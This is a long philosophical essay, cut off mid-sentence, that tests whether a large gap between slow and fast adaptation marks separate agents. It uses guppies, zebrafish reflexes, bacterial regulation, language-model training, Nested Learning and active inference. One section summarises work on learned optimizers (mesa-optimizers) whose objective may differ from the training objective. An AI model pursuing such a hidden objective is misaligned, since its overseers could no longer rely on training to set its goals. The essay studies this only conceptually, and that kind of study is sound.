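# Does a Gap Between Fast and Slow Adaptation Mark an Agent?

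## The idea that a difference in speed separates one agent from another

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists use "agent" broadly to mean a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of some goal. People and dogs are uncontroversial examples, while plants, companies and neural networks are more disputed. Agents are harder to identify when one candidate sits inside another. A species changes over many generations through natural selection, and each animal in it learns during its own life. Natural selection and the animal may be two agents, or perhaps only the animal is one. One tempting answer is that they are separate agents because the species changes much more slowly than the animal. The same reasoning applies to artificial neural networks, which also change at more than one speed.

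### One fish at three speeds

The Trinidadian guppy, a small freshwater fish, is a good case because biologists have timed both its evolution and its learning. Van der Zee, Whiting and colleagues (2022) recount in *Rapid genomic convergent evolution in experimental populations of Trinidadian guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* that when biologists moved guppies from streams with many predators to streams with few, the descendants evolved towards the traits of guppies native to the safer streams in as few as eight generations. At 7.9 months per generation, that is a little over five years.

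Learning is far quicker. In *The propensity for re-triggered predation fear in a prey fish*, Crane, Feyten and colleagues (2020) exposed some guppies once to a strong dose of the chemicals that injured guppy skin releases. A day later, these fish reacted fearfully to an unfamiliar smell. After eight days their fear had faded, but it persisted in guppies that had received nine weaker doses.

Reactions are faster still. Bony fish escape danger with a C-start, in which the fish snaps its body into a C shape and shoots away. In zebrafish larvae, it begins about 6 milliseconds after a sudden stimulus (Roberts, Bill and Glanzman, 2013, *Learning and memory in zebrafish larvae*). In a young coral-reef fish, the average was 15 milliseconds (Ramasamy, Allan and McCormick, 2015, *Plasticity of Escape Responses*). The figure for guppies is presumably similar. So the same kind of animal changes over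 about five years and over about a day, and reacts within a few hundredths of a second.

Large language models show a similar spread in speed. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, over weeks or months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense because hardware and algorithms improve in the meantime. With its weights fixed, a model can still pick up a pattern from the text it is given within a single conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the head of the AI company Anthropic gave the example of a model that continues a list of house prices and floor areas by, in effect,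 fitting a line to it. Producing a single output, a word or a piece of one, takes a fraction of a second.

The stages of adaptation in models and humans do not correspond one to one. Amodei places the training of weights somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning. Training has to do part of what evolution does and part of what learning does, because a model starts from random weights, while an animal is born with a brain that evolution has already wired.

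### Acting fast and adapting fast

Some definitions make the idea precise enough to test. An adaptation process changes how a system responds in a way that improves its fit to some standard. For evolution the standard is reproductive success, and for training it is a score that engineers choose. The adaptation timescale is the typical time the process needs to make a substantial change. A timescale gap is a large ratio, T_slow / T_fast, between two of these timescales within one system. The guppy's timescales of five years and one day give a ratio of roughly 1,800. A model that trains for three months and adapts to a prompt in one minute has a ratio of about 130,000.

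These ratios are rough, both because their inputs are rough and because the time a "substantial change" takes depends on which trait is measured and for how long. Yang, De Waele and colleagues (2025), in *Adult predation shapes the evolution of swimming performance in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, studied guppies from lines in which a live predator had culled the adults for three generations. Females from these lines reached 37.0 centimetres a second before tiring, compared with 34.5 for females from protected lines, but males showed no detectable difference. *Metabolic rate evolves rapidly and in parallel with the pace of life*, a study of guppy metabolism, shows that measured rates of evolution are lower over longer intervals. This imprecision is probably too small to matter for a ratio in the thousands, but it would matter for a ratio of three.

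The escape reaction does not belong in the ratio, because reacting is not adapting. A pocket calculator, for example, has a reaction time but no adaptation timescale. Roberts, Reichl and colleagues (2011), in *Habituation of the C-Start Response in Larval Zebrafish Exhibits Several Distinct Phases*, played 120 brief sound pulses to zebrafish larvae, one a second, and filmed the fish at high speed. The larvae responded to the first pulse with a C-start, the escape reaction, 83% of the time. Ten seconds after the last pulse none of them responded, a fading that biologists call habituation. After a minute 25% responded, and after fifteen minutes 67% did, which was statistically indistinguishable from the initial rate. The reflex takes milliseconds, and changing it took up to two minutes, some ten thousand times longer. Heavier training, in ten spaced blocks of 900 pulses, reduced the response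 for at least 25 minutes but less than an hour, and the 2013 review describes another schedule whose effect lasted at least 18 hours. One reflex can therefore have a single reaction time and several adaptation timescales.

Absolute speed does not matter either, because the idea applies only to nested processes, in which a slow process shapes the system where a fast one runs. Human evolution shaped the brain that learns carpentry, and training sets the weights that a model later uses for in-context learning. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug within weeks, while an apprentice may need years to master a trade, and even guppies can evolve in about the time that some apprenticeships take. These are not counterexamples, because the evolution of bacteria or guppies did not build the apprentice's brain.

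### Outer and inner optimizers

No author appears to defend the claim that speed alone marks off an agent. The thesis is a reconstruction, an assumption that a common way of describing nested systems invites without anyone quite stating it. (Machine learning has a relative of it, in schemes that sort the parts of a system by how often they update.)

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels. The outer level is slow and needs many trials, but it learns from a signal that nobody can fake, such as death or bankruptcy. The inner level learns quickly and from few trials, but it follows stand-in signals that may mislead it. For example, a company that learns only whether it has gone bankrupt gets one bit of information about billions of decisions, far too little to tell which of them were bad. So managers use quicker measures, such as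 daily user numbers, and bankruptcy eventually removes the firms whose measures misled them.

Gwern's clearest example from AI is a DeepMind system that learned a capture-the-flag video game. Within each match, every agent learned from points for actions such as attacks and captured flags. An agent could earn many points and still lose, so a slower process acted on the population of 30, replacing poor performers with mutated copies of better ones. This process changed the agents' internal rewards and the settings of their learning procedure.

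The levels in these examples differ in more than speed. They also follow different signals, and one needs far more trials than the other, so the examples cannot show which difference matters. Speed can still look decisive. Evolution built the human brain, but it "plays no role at 'runtime'," in Gwern's phrase, so it cannot step in while a person is making a decision. The inner level has to manage on its own, which makes it look like an agent. Gwern used the examples for a different purpose, to explain why crude, slow methods persist beside clever, fast ones. One of the essay's cases also suggests that a slow outer process may adapt very little. Markets weed out companies, but companies cannot copy themselves faithfully the way bacteria do, so whatever makes one firm good mostly fails to accumulate across generations of firms.

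Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a similar two-level arrangement to raise a safety problem. Training is itself an optimizer, and it may produce a network that is also an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer (in plainer terms, a learned optimizer). The learned optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training. They illustrate this with evolution, which selected for the spread of genes and produced humans who sometimes choose to have no children, though they offer it only as an evocative analogy. They treat the two objectives separately because, once training ends, the network's outputs no longer depend on the training objective, only on what is now inside the network, and this is true however long training took.

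*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer without reference to speed. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through options, such as plans or possible outputs, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on how its behaviour looks from outside. Training algorithms and planning programs qualify, but plants do not, since on this view they carry out responses that evolution selected beforehand.

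Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that this definition captures only one of two things people mean by optimization. Selection tries many options, evaluates them and keeps the better ones. Examples are natural selection and simulated annealing, a computer search that proposes a candidate solution, gets a score and tries again. Control steers along a single path using feedback, like a heat-seeking missile, which cannot go back and fly a different route. Demski grants that these are loose clusters without a formal definition, and many systems combine them. A chess program selects among moves internally but, seen from outside, steers through a single game. Selection is the fast inner process in the chess program and the slow outer process in evolution, so the distinction between selection and control does not match the one between fast and slow.

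"Agent" and "optimizer" are also different concepts, and something can be one without being the other. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, is an optimizer in the narrow sense, but Hubinger and colleagues think of it as a straightforward algorithm, not an intelligent agent. Plants fail the narrow definition, but Demski considers them "relatively agentic". He holds that things become agent-like somewhere before internal search appears, on a scale that runs from bottle caps and thermostats up to chess programs. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for having a coherent objective. Someone who finds a large timescale gap with no learned optimizer on the fast side would therefore need a further argument to show that there is no agent there either.

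### Three forms of the thesis

The thesis has three versions, which vary in strength, and different evidence would refute each. All three are about agentic levels. An agentic level is a process that belongs to a nested set and counts as an agent in its own right.

According to the necessity claim, a process can be a separate agentic level only if there is a large timescale gap between it and the process that shapes it. A counterexample would be a nested pair of processes that adapt at about the same rate, where the inner one is still an agent. The outer process must actually shape the inner one. A planning program that an engineer wrote by hand may well be an agent, but no outer adaptation process shapes it, so the claim does not apply to it. The test of agency also must not depend on speed, or the argument would be circular.

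The converse claim, sufficiency, is that nested processes are each agents wherever the gap between them is large. A large gap with a non-agent on either side would refute it. On the slow side, whether evolution is an agent is a long-running question. On the fast side, the muted escape reflex is a fairly serious candidate for a non-agent. Köcher and Straumann (2025), in *Habituation learning*, call habituation the simplest form of non-associative learning, which is learning that does not link one stimulus to another. Habituation helps an animal save energy by filtering out stimuli that do not matter, so it is an adaptation process by the definition above. It takes about two minutes. If zebrafish evolve at anything like the pace of guppies, the ratio between the two timescales is above a million, yet hardly anyone would call the habituating reflex an agent distinct from the fish. A defender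 could answer that the agent on the fast side is the whole fish, and that habituation is a small part of its learning. That may be right, but it relies on something other than the gap to identify the fish as the agent.

A reflex that never changed would be a weaker objection, because it would involve no second adaptation process and so no timescale gap. It would count only against a looser version of the claim, in which any fast process is enough.

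The evidence claim is the most modest. It treats a gap as a sign of a separate agent, which may mislead in a given case but is worth something on average:

P(agent | gap) > P(agent | no gap)

A single awkward case cannot refute a claim about averages. One would have to show that, across many nested systems, agents turn up no more often where the gap is large than where it is small. A subtler result would leave the inequality standing but take away most of its interest. Suppose that some other feature F, such as an internal state that stands for a goal, both makes a process an agent and tends to occur in systems with large gaps. Then, once one knows whether F is present, learning about the gap adds nothing:

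P(agent | gap, F) = P(agent | F)

with the same equality holding where F is absent. Telling these possibilities apart takes systems in which the gap varies while F stays the same, or F varies while the gap stays the same.

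## Formal theories that sort processes by speed

The sufficiency claim, that a large gap is enough to make each side an agent, should find its strongest support in mathematical theories of learning, because several of them divide a system into levels by how fast its parts change. If the claim is true, those levels should be agents. The theories come from machine learning, evolutionary biology and neuroscience, and "fast" does not have the same meaning in all of them.

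### Counting updates

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) treat a neural network and the procedure that trains it as a single collection of learning problems, each running at its own rate. They want language models to keep acquiring lasting knowledge after training ends, which current models don't do. They took the idea of ordering the problems by rate from brain waves, which range from about one cycle a second to more than a hundred.

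They define the update frequency of a component A, written f_A, as the number of times it updates per unit of time, where one unit is a single update step on a single data point. Component A is faster than component B if either of these holds:

- f_A > f_B
- f_A = f_B, and computing B's state at time t requires A's state at time t

Components share a level if they update equally often and neither needs the other. (The paper numbers its levels confusingly. The text gives higher levels lower frequencies, while a worked example labels the slowest part the first level. "Faster" and "slower" avoid the problem.)

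Linear attention shows the rule at work. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each new token, a word or a piece of one, draw on earlier tokens. The linear variant keeps a running summary of the text in a matrix M. Trained weights called projections turn each token into a key k, a value v and a query q, and then

M_t = M_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = M_t q_t

The first line stores a value under its key, and the second retrieves whatever matches the query. Suppose a training sequence has 1,000 tokens. The memory M changes 1,000 times during the sequence, and training adjusts the projections once, after the sequence ends. If the sequence counts as one data point, the update frequencies are 1,000 for the memory and 1 for the projections. After training, the projections never change, so the ratio of the two frequencies has no upper limit.

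There is a large gap here between fast and slow adaptation, with learning on both sides. One reason to think the memory M is an agent is that Behrouz and colleagues give every level its own objective, which sounds like a mark of agency. They show that the update to M is exactly one step of gradient descent on −⟨M k_t, v_t⟩, which decreases as M's response to the key k_t aligns more closely with the value v_t.

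In this case, though, the objective comes free with the arithmetic. Take any quantity z that grows by addition:

z_{t+1} = z_t + u_t

Adding u_t to a state z is always a step of gradient descent, with step size 1, on −⟨z, u_t⟩. A car's odometer fits this description because it adds the distance just driven to its reading, but no one would conclude that it has a goal. The linear memory is not an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it only adds and does not search, and its objective appears only in the mathematician's description of it.

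The second example removes the gap. Plain gradient descent moves a network's weights W according to the current gradient g, which shows how the error changes as the weights change. Many training procedures add momentum, a fading total of past gradients, which smooths the path:

m_{t+1} = α m_t − η g_{t+1}

W_{t+1} = W_t + m_{t+1}

Here η sets the step size and α, a little below 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. After 1,000 steps, the momentum term m and the weights have each updated 1,000 times, so their frequencies are equal. But computing the new weights requires the new momentum, so the tie-break ranks momentum as faster, and Behrouz and colleagues count two levels. Their definition of a level therefore doesn't require a gap in update rate, because dependence can also separate two components.

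A defender of the thesis could fairly object that update frequency is the wrong measure, because an adaptation timescale depends on substantial change, and something can update constantly while changing very little. With α at the common value of 0.9, Behrouz and colleagues calculate that roughly the last 43 gradients supply 99% of the momentum term. Its contents therefore turn over within a few dozen steps, while the weights may take many thousands to learn a task. Measured this way, there is a gap after all, but momentum then becomes a counterexample to the claim that such a gap is sufficient for agency. Nobody calls momentum an agent, even though it adapts quickly to recent gradients and the slower weights shape the gradients it receives.

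Sorting by frequency does not even guarantee that one level shapes another. The definition of a nested system does not require its levels to interact, and Behrouz and colleagues treat the transfer of knowledge between levels as a separate design choice. In early versions of linear attention, for instance, M starts every sequence at zero. In later versions, training also chooses M's starting state, so the memory already holds something useful when each text begins. The frequencies are the same in the early and later versions, but the slow process shapes the fast one more in the later versions.

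### Evolution as learning at several speeds

In *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021), Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues apply similar ideas to living things, and ultimately to the whole universe. They choose a timescale τ (tau) on which to watch a system, then sort every variable into one of three classes by how quickly it changes compared with τ. A variable can change class when τ changes, as the following table shows.

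| Class | Typical time to change | When τ is one lifetime | When τ is thousands of generations or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Much shorter than τ | The surroundings and the organism's momentary state | These, plus bodily traits that have settled |
| Intermediate | About τ | Traits that adjust to conditions | Quickly evolving parts of the genome |
| Slow | Much longer than τ | The genome | The conserved core of the genome |

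Bacteria illustrate the classes on the shorter view. Their surroundings can change within milliseconds or seconds. When the available sugar changes from glucose to galactose, a bacterium switches on different genes over minutes to hours. Changing the population's genome takes far longer, because a mutation has to spread over many generations.

In the mathematical model, a neural network stands for the organism and its environment together. The states of its neurons are the fast variables. Its weights are the slower ones, and they change by gradient descent on a loss function, a measure of how badly the organism predicts its environment. The learning rate γ can differ between timescales, which gives each scale a clock of its own:

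t_τ ∝ γ(τ) t

If γ is 1,000 times higher for the fast variables, they complete 1,000 units of learning for every one the slow variables complete. The slow variables can therefore "outsource" computation to the fast ones. For example, a bacterium's genome encodes a switch that tracks which sugar is present, so the genome itself doesn't have to. The fast variables can in turn use the slow ones as long-term memory. A newly divided bacterium inherits the switch rather than having to develop it.

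Information passes quickly from slow variables to fast ones, as when a cell makes proteins from its genes, but returns much more slowly, through mutation and selection. Vanchurin and colleagues argue that the slow variables should be largely insulated from the fast ones. The slow variables set the rules that the fast ones follow, and an organism that rewrote those rules after every event would do badly.

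The first of the paper's seven principles assumes that a loss function exists, which is automatically true in the model because a neural network always trains on some loss. *Evolution is Driven by Natural Autoencoding* (2022) rejects this assumption, arguing that evolution computes no fitness and optimizes nothing, and that interactions which happen to repeat simply persist. Vanchurin and colleagues describe the gaps between frequencies as a generic consequence of learning, but they rely on earlier work for this claim and do not derive the gaps found in organisms.

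Vanchurin and colleagues treat the direction of information flow more fully. An organism in their model stores the regularities of its environment as a set of waves of different frequencies, and predicts the future by adding them up, slowest first. The sum is the same in any order, so the slow-to-fast direction comes from how they arrange the calculation. This order is practical because the slow waves alone already give a usable rough forecast. The remaining steps are interpretation. The clock equation compares rates but does not show that one variable delegates work to another, and the model does not itself identify the slow variables with genomes, though that reading is natural. Vanchurin and colleagues call the paper an outline whose testable implications remain to be worked out.

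Even if the whole theory is correct, it does not identify agents. Vanchurin and colleagues say that "learning" and "observation" in their sense imply no mind, and that even an inanimate thing counts as an observer if it reacts through feedback. Their observer is also on the slow side of the gap, because an organism has to outlast the fluctuations it learns to predict. In Gwern's examples and in the work on learned optimizers, the candidate for a new agent was on the fast side. Both descriptions can be true of one animal, which changes more slowly than the weather and faster than its species, so a gap in speed is not enough to tell us which side to search for an agent.

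The dependence on τ is a further problem, because a stretch of genome can be constant on one choice of τ and adaptable on another, yet no agent appears or vanishes when a biologist decides to study a longer period. The theory itself also requires more than speed for some groupings. The journal version, *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*, states that selection among populations arises when the populations are genetically distinct enough and compete with one another. It also notes that separating slow storage from fast working parts is not enough for life, since computers and record players do it too.

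### Several speeds in one agent

The third scheme, a neuroscience framework called active inference, starts with an agent and sorts the processes inside it. It describes perception, learning and action as ways of reducing one quantity, called free energy. Roughly, free energy is high when an agent's model of the world fits its sensations poorly or is needlessly complicated.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four processes in such an agent. For someone who hears a noise at home, perception concerns the current state of the world, such as whether the dog is barking. Learning, in the paper's narrow sense, concerns the parameters, such as how often the dog barks when a visitor comes. Structure learning concerns which causes exist, such as whether visitors affect the barking. Model reduction prunes parts of the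 model that the evidence does not support.

Each process may run more slowly than the one before it, because each needs more data. A single bark can show that the dog is barking, but estimating a rate takes many visits, and telling a cause from a coincidence takes more. In simulations, researchers set the gap by choosing how many observations to collect before each update. They commonly update the states after every observation, the parameters after a small batch and the structure after a larger one. With batches of 100 and 10,000 observations, learning would run 100 times slower than perception, and structure learning 10,000 times slower.

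The brain may work in a similar way. Da Costa and colleagues point to evidence that the firing rates of neurons, which change quickly, carry perception, while learning slowly changes the strength of connections. They ask whether even slower changes in connectivity encode causal structure.

All of these processes belong to one agent, and the mathematics reflects this. With the averaging left out, free energy splits into a sum:

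F = D_structure + D_parameters + D_states − log P(d)

Each D measures how far the agent's beliefs about one of these are from the best beliefs the data d would support. The last term measures how badly the agent's model as a whole predicts the data. The processes run at different speeds, but they reduce different parts of the same total for the same agent. If large gaps in speed were enough to mark separate agents, someone wondering about a dog would contain several agents. One could accept that conclusion, but the difference in speed gives no reason to.

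Structure learning can also describe how new individuals form. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry, 2019) applies the term to evolutionary transitions in which units that once replicated independently combine into a larger one. Da Costa and colleagues apply it to one individual revising its beliefs about causes. So the same kind of slow process may or may not involve the formation of a new agent.

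These theories identify levels of learning. To get from there to agents, the sufficiency claim needs a further premise.

### Adding a boundary

The best candidate for that premise is a boundary, and it comes from the same school as active inference. Friston, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics*, model evolution and individual development as coupled slow and fast processes. They do not think the difference in speed is enough to pick out an organism. To speak of a "thing" at all, they hold, one has to divide the relevant states into four groups:

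- internal states, such as chemical concentrations inside a cell
- sensory states, such as the activity of its receptors
- active states, such as the filaments that move it
- external states, which are everything else

External states can affect internal states only through sensory states, and internal states can affect external states only through active states. Sensory and active states together form the boundary, called a Markov blanket.

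This addition is promising because, under the theory's assumptions, the inside of such a thing behaves as if it were inferring what lies outside and acting to keep its sensations within an expected range. That is much closer to agency than adding up gradients. The premise also gives speed a role. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) builds larger things out of smaller ones by eliminating their internal states and separating the slow movements of their boundaries from the fast ones, which then act as noise. The procedure can be repeated, and *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) describes how larger and slower dynamics then emerge from smaller and faster ones and constrain them in turn.

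*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes the conditions for a group of agents to form one larger agent. The parts of their boundaries that face the outside world become a collective boundary, and the parts that face other members become internal. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) adds that nested boundaries leave each level some autonomy while larger scales coordinate it. A gap in speed would then separate two agents if the processes on each side had their own boundary.

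The boundary may even depend on the gap between fast and slow processes. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) reports Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo's objection that if the boundary screens off the inside from the outside at every moment, the inside can hold no more information about the outside than the boundary currently does. That would seem to rule out long-term memory. Defenders have replied that the condition might hold over short periods while slow variables gather information over longer ones. This reply is intuitive but unproven, and if it works, an agent with long-term memory needs processes that run at two or more speeds.

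The boundary requirement is too permissive, and the momentum term is an example. If the training data and the network's weights count as external states, the current gradient is a sensory state, because it depends on both. The stored total of past gradients is an internal state, and the step that training applies to the weights is an active state. The weights affect the stored total only through the gradient, and the total affects the weights only through the step, which is the required pattern of influences. The momentum term therefore has a gap (on the measure that favours the thesis), an objective and a boundary, even though it is just a fading sum of past gradients.

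Friston and colleagues also assume that the system has a steady state, meaning that the probability of finding it in any given condition stays constant or changes very slowly. A defender of the theory could argue that this excludes the momentum term, because a network in the middle of training does not meet the requirement. But late in training the weights may hover around a good solution for a long time, and it would be strange if the momentum term became an agent then.

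The zebrafish's habituating escape reflex raises the same difficulty in biology. Friston and colleagues mention that researchers already discuss what counts as inside a spinal reflex arc, so drawing a boundary around a reflex is plausible. One could call reflexes and momentum terms very simple agents. That position is consistent, but it preserves the sufficiency claim by broadening "agent" to include the cases that were supposed to test the claim.

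An agent may also need something at stake, which is roughly what *Teleodynamic Learning* (ter Horst and Zambrano, 2026) proposes. The paper defines a kind of learning system with two timescales and an internal resource that the system both gains and uses through its activity. The system must also have a beneficiary, something that gains from the system's behaviour and persists because of it. In the paper's test system, which sorts data with logical rules, the beneficiary is the collection of rules. The fast process adjusts the rules' parameters on every example, and the slow one occasionally adds or splits a rule. A correct answer adds 10 units of the resource and a wrong one removes 10. Adding a rule uses 5 units and splitting one uses 8. When the resource reaches zero, the system "dies", losing all its rules and starting again.

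The system sorted irises into three species with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But it could not have died while its structure was still able to change. It started with 10,000 units, and the slow process had to stop after 500 steps or 20 changes of structure. Even if every answer had been wrong and every change had been a split, the system would have lost only 5,160 units in that time, so it always had enough to add the next rule. The score by which it chose its actions did include the units a rule used, but they added at most 0.008. Ter Horst and Zambrano also require structural change to stop on its own. They report that it did so in most runs, but only the imposed limits guarantee that it stops.

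A tighter budget would solve the problem with the stakes, but the system still could not act on its surroundings, because its answer about one iris does not affect which iris it gets next.

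## Biological theories that require distinct rates

A living cell, unlike the iris-sorting program, acts on its surroundings, and it dies if it acts badly for long enough. Proponents of the organisational approach in theoretical biology start from this fact and study how a cell's parts must depend on one another to keep it alive. Some of them argue that a cell can regulate itself only if the regulating part and the regulated part run at different rates. This argument is probably the best support for the necessity claim, that an agent must run at a very different speed from the process that shapes it.

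### Constraints

The argument, as Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2016) make it in *Biological regulation*, begins with the idea of a constraint. A structure constrains a process if two conditions hold:

- on the timescale typical of the process, the process leaves the structure unchanged
- on that same timescale, the process runs differently with the structure than without it

An enzyme is the standard example of a constraint. It speeds up a chemical reaction without being changed by it. Over longer periods enzymes wear out and the cell has to replace them, so an enzyme is a constraint only on the short timescale of its reaction. The cell's membrane is another kind of constraint. It stops molecules from drifting away, which keeps them concentrated enough to react.

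A difference in speed is therefore part of what a constraint is. That alone does little to identify agents, because a copper pipe also constrains the water that runs through it. A cell differs from the pipe because its constraints make one another. Enzymes build the membrane and other enzymes, and the membrane holds the enzymes and their raw materials together. This circular network produces and maintains all the cell's components, and Bich and colleagues call it the constitutive regime.

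### Why feedback is not regulation

The constitutive regime can absorb some disturbances without a dedicated mechanism. If a nutrient runs short, the reactions that use it slow down, as do the reactions that depend on their products, and the network may settle into a new balance. This is called dynamic stability, and it arises from the network as a whole.

Feedback can make the balance more stable. Suppose enzyme E carries out the first step in a chain of reactions that ends in product N, and N can bind to E and switch it off. A surplus of N then slows its own production, and a shortage speeds it up. Many biologists would call this regulation, but Bich and colleagues do not. The concentration of N determines how fast E works, and the output of the chain determines the concentration of N, so no part of the loop is independent of the process it adjusts. They accept that the case is borderline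 because it is a sophisticated way to stay stable.

Dynamic stability can be slow because a change must spread through many local interactions before the network settles, so a larger network takes longer to respond. A network with several stable states may also settle into the wrong one. A dedicated part that detects the change and switches the network directly would avoid both problems. This argument is qualitative, but it plausibly explains why complex cells would need more than feedback.

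### Five requirements

Bich and colleagues list what that something must be like. If C is the constitutive regime and R is the regulating part, then:

1. C produces R.
2. R is dynamically decoupled from C, which means that it works at a different rate and does not depend on the same chemical quantities.
3. A specific change inside or outside the cell activates R. A change in the amount of R does not.
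4. R switches the cell from one constitutive regime to another.
5. The new regime copes with the change that activated R, so the cell can survive a wider range of conditions.

The lac operon, a set of bacterial genes for digesting the sugar lactose, meets all five requirements. One protein, the lac repressor, blocks the genes unless lactose is present. Another protein helps activate them, but only when glucose is scarce. The bacterium therefore makes its lactose enzymes only when lactose is present and glucose, the more efficient fuel, is scarce. A cell contains about four copies of the repressor, and this number stays stable. Lactose changes how tightly the repressor binds to the DNA but not the number of copies, so the third requirement holds.

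Bich and colleagues call decoupling necessary for regulation but not sufficient, because R must also help to maintain the whole system. For example, some viruses lie dormant in a bacterium's DNA, and the cell copies them along with its own genes. Damage to the DNA can activate such a virus, which then multiplies and bursts the cell. The virus responds to a specific trigger and redirects the cell's chemistry, much as a regulator would, but it fails the fifth requirement because it kills the cell.

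### How a bacterium steers

Chemotaxis, movement towards or away from a chemical, is the other main example. Bacteria such as *E. coli* swim by rotating long filaments called flagella. When the flagella turn counter-clockwise the cell runs forward, and when they turn clockwise it tumbles and ends up facing a new direction. The signal travels in four steps:

1. Receptors respond to a change in the concentration of an attractant or a repellent.
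2. An active receptor causes a protein called CheY to gain a phosphate group.
3. CheY now binds less readily to the receptor and more readily to FliM, a protein in the motor's switch.
4. The motor reverses from counter-clockwise to clockwise, and the cell tumbles.

In *E. coli*, worsening conditions activate the receptors, which makes the cell tumble sooner. When conditions improve, the cell runs for longer, so on average it drifts towards food.

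Metabolism builds CheY and supplies the energy, but when CheY acts depends on its structure and on whether it carries a phosphate group, not on metabolism. The receptors and signalling proteins therefore make up R, which modulates the motor and operates independently of metabolism.

To respond to a rise or fall, the cell also has to compare the present with the recent past. A slower process makes this possible. Enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors, or remove them, until the receptors return to their usual level of activity at the current concentration. Because methylation lags behind the concentration, it works as a short memory. (The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed a comparable pair of feedback loops, in which a slower loop readjusts a faster one.)

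A simple model shows what the difference in speed contributes. Let c be the concentration, m the memory of it, and y the signal that reaches the motor:

dm/dt = (c − m) / τ_m

dy/dt = ((c − m) − y) / τ_s

Here τ_m is the time the memory takes to catch up, and τ_s is the time the signal takes to reach the motor. If the concentration suddenly rises by one unit, the signal at the motor climbs to a peak and then fades. The peak's height depends on the ratio of the two times.

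| Speed of memory compared with signalling | Peak signal at the motor |
|---|---|
| 100 times slower | 0.95 |
| 10 times slower | 0.77 |
| Equal | 0.37 |
| 10 times faster | 0.08 |

A slow memory clearly helps, because if the memory is much faster than the signal, the receptors readjust before the motor can respond. But the signal weakens smoothly as the gap closes, and more than a third of it remains when there is no gap. Random noise, which the model leaves out, might obscure a signal of that size in a real cell. Even so, the model's results suggest only that a gap improves steering, not that steering requires one.

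### Operating and adapting

The second requirement is about how quickly parts of the cell operate, while the necessity claim is about rates of adaptation. CheY's effect on the motor is a response, like the zebrafish's escape reaction. Methylation is adaptation, because it changes how the cell responds to a given concentration. A bacterium whose receptors never readjusted would steer poorly, but its signalling pathway could still run at a different rate from its metabolism and be just as decoupled.

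The relation between C and R also differs from that between the nested processes described earlier. C builds R, as training builds a network, but a cell does not improve its CheY protein by making more of it. Evolution improved the protein, and it also shaped metabolism. So even if regulation requires distinct rates of operation, it doesn't follow that an agent requires a timescale gap.

It is also doubtful that regulation depends on distinct rates. Bich and colleagues define decoupling by distinct intrinsic rates, but then explain it as R being "stoichiometrically free" of C, meaning that the amount of material C produces does not determine what R does. In both of their examples, the evidence for decoupling is that a protein's structure, not its concentration, determines when it acts. This would be equally good evidence of independence if R and C ran at the same speed.

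The chemoton, a hypothetical minimal cell devised by the chemical engineer Tibor Gánti, helps distinguish independence from speed. It consists of three self-reproducing cycles: a metabolism, a template molecule that copies itself, and a membrane. The cycles supply one another with materials in fixed proportions, so if nutrients become scarce, all three adjust together. Simulations support Gánti's view that the system is stable, but no part of it regulates the others.

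The three cycles are not perfectly synchronized, however. The template starts copying only when its raw materials pass a threshold, so it can lag behind the other cycles. Gánti and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thought this lag might be an early form of regulation. Bich and colleagues reply that it only delays the response, which still depends on all three cycles. So even on their account, a difference in timing is not enough for decoupling.

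Decoupling also seems possible without a difference in timing. Suppose the template contains two kinds of building block, A and B. Metabolism limits how many of each are available but does not fix their order. The sequences AABB and ABAB use the same materials and could take equally long to copy, yet they might fold into different shapes and affect the rest of the cell differently. Bich and colleagues give sequence as an example of stoichiometric freedom, and they allow that a more elaborate chemoton could contain a decoupled regulator. A defender of the rate condition could point out that a sequence has to last while the metabolism around it turns over, but every constraint, including the copper pipe, involves that difference in speed.

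### From regulation to agency

Bich and colleagues distinguish agency from mere regulation by the functions that R controls. When R controls a function by which the cell deals with its environment, such as movement, they call the result adaptive agency. Chemotaxis qualifies, but the lac operon, which changes the cell's internal chemistry, is presumably regulation without agency. This account makes regulation one way to be an agent, while the necessity claim requires it to be the only way.

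A well-known definition of agency from the same broad tradition gives reason to doubt that a gap between fast and slow adaptation marks an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for agency. Individuality means the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the line. Asymmetry means the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment. Normativity means the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. The paper tests these conditions on several cases.

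| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent in this interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

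Asymmetry is the hardest condition to pin down. It cannot simply mean that the system supplies the energy, because a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Nor can it mean that the system dominates the physical interaction throughout, because someone who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues express the condition as follows:

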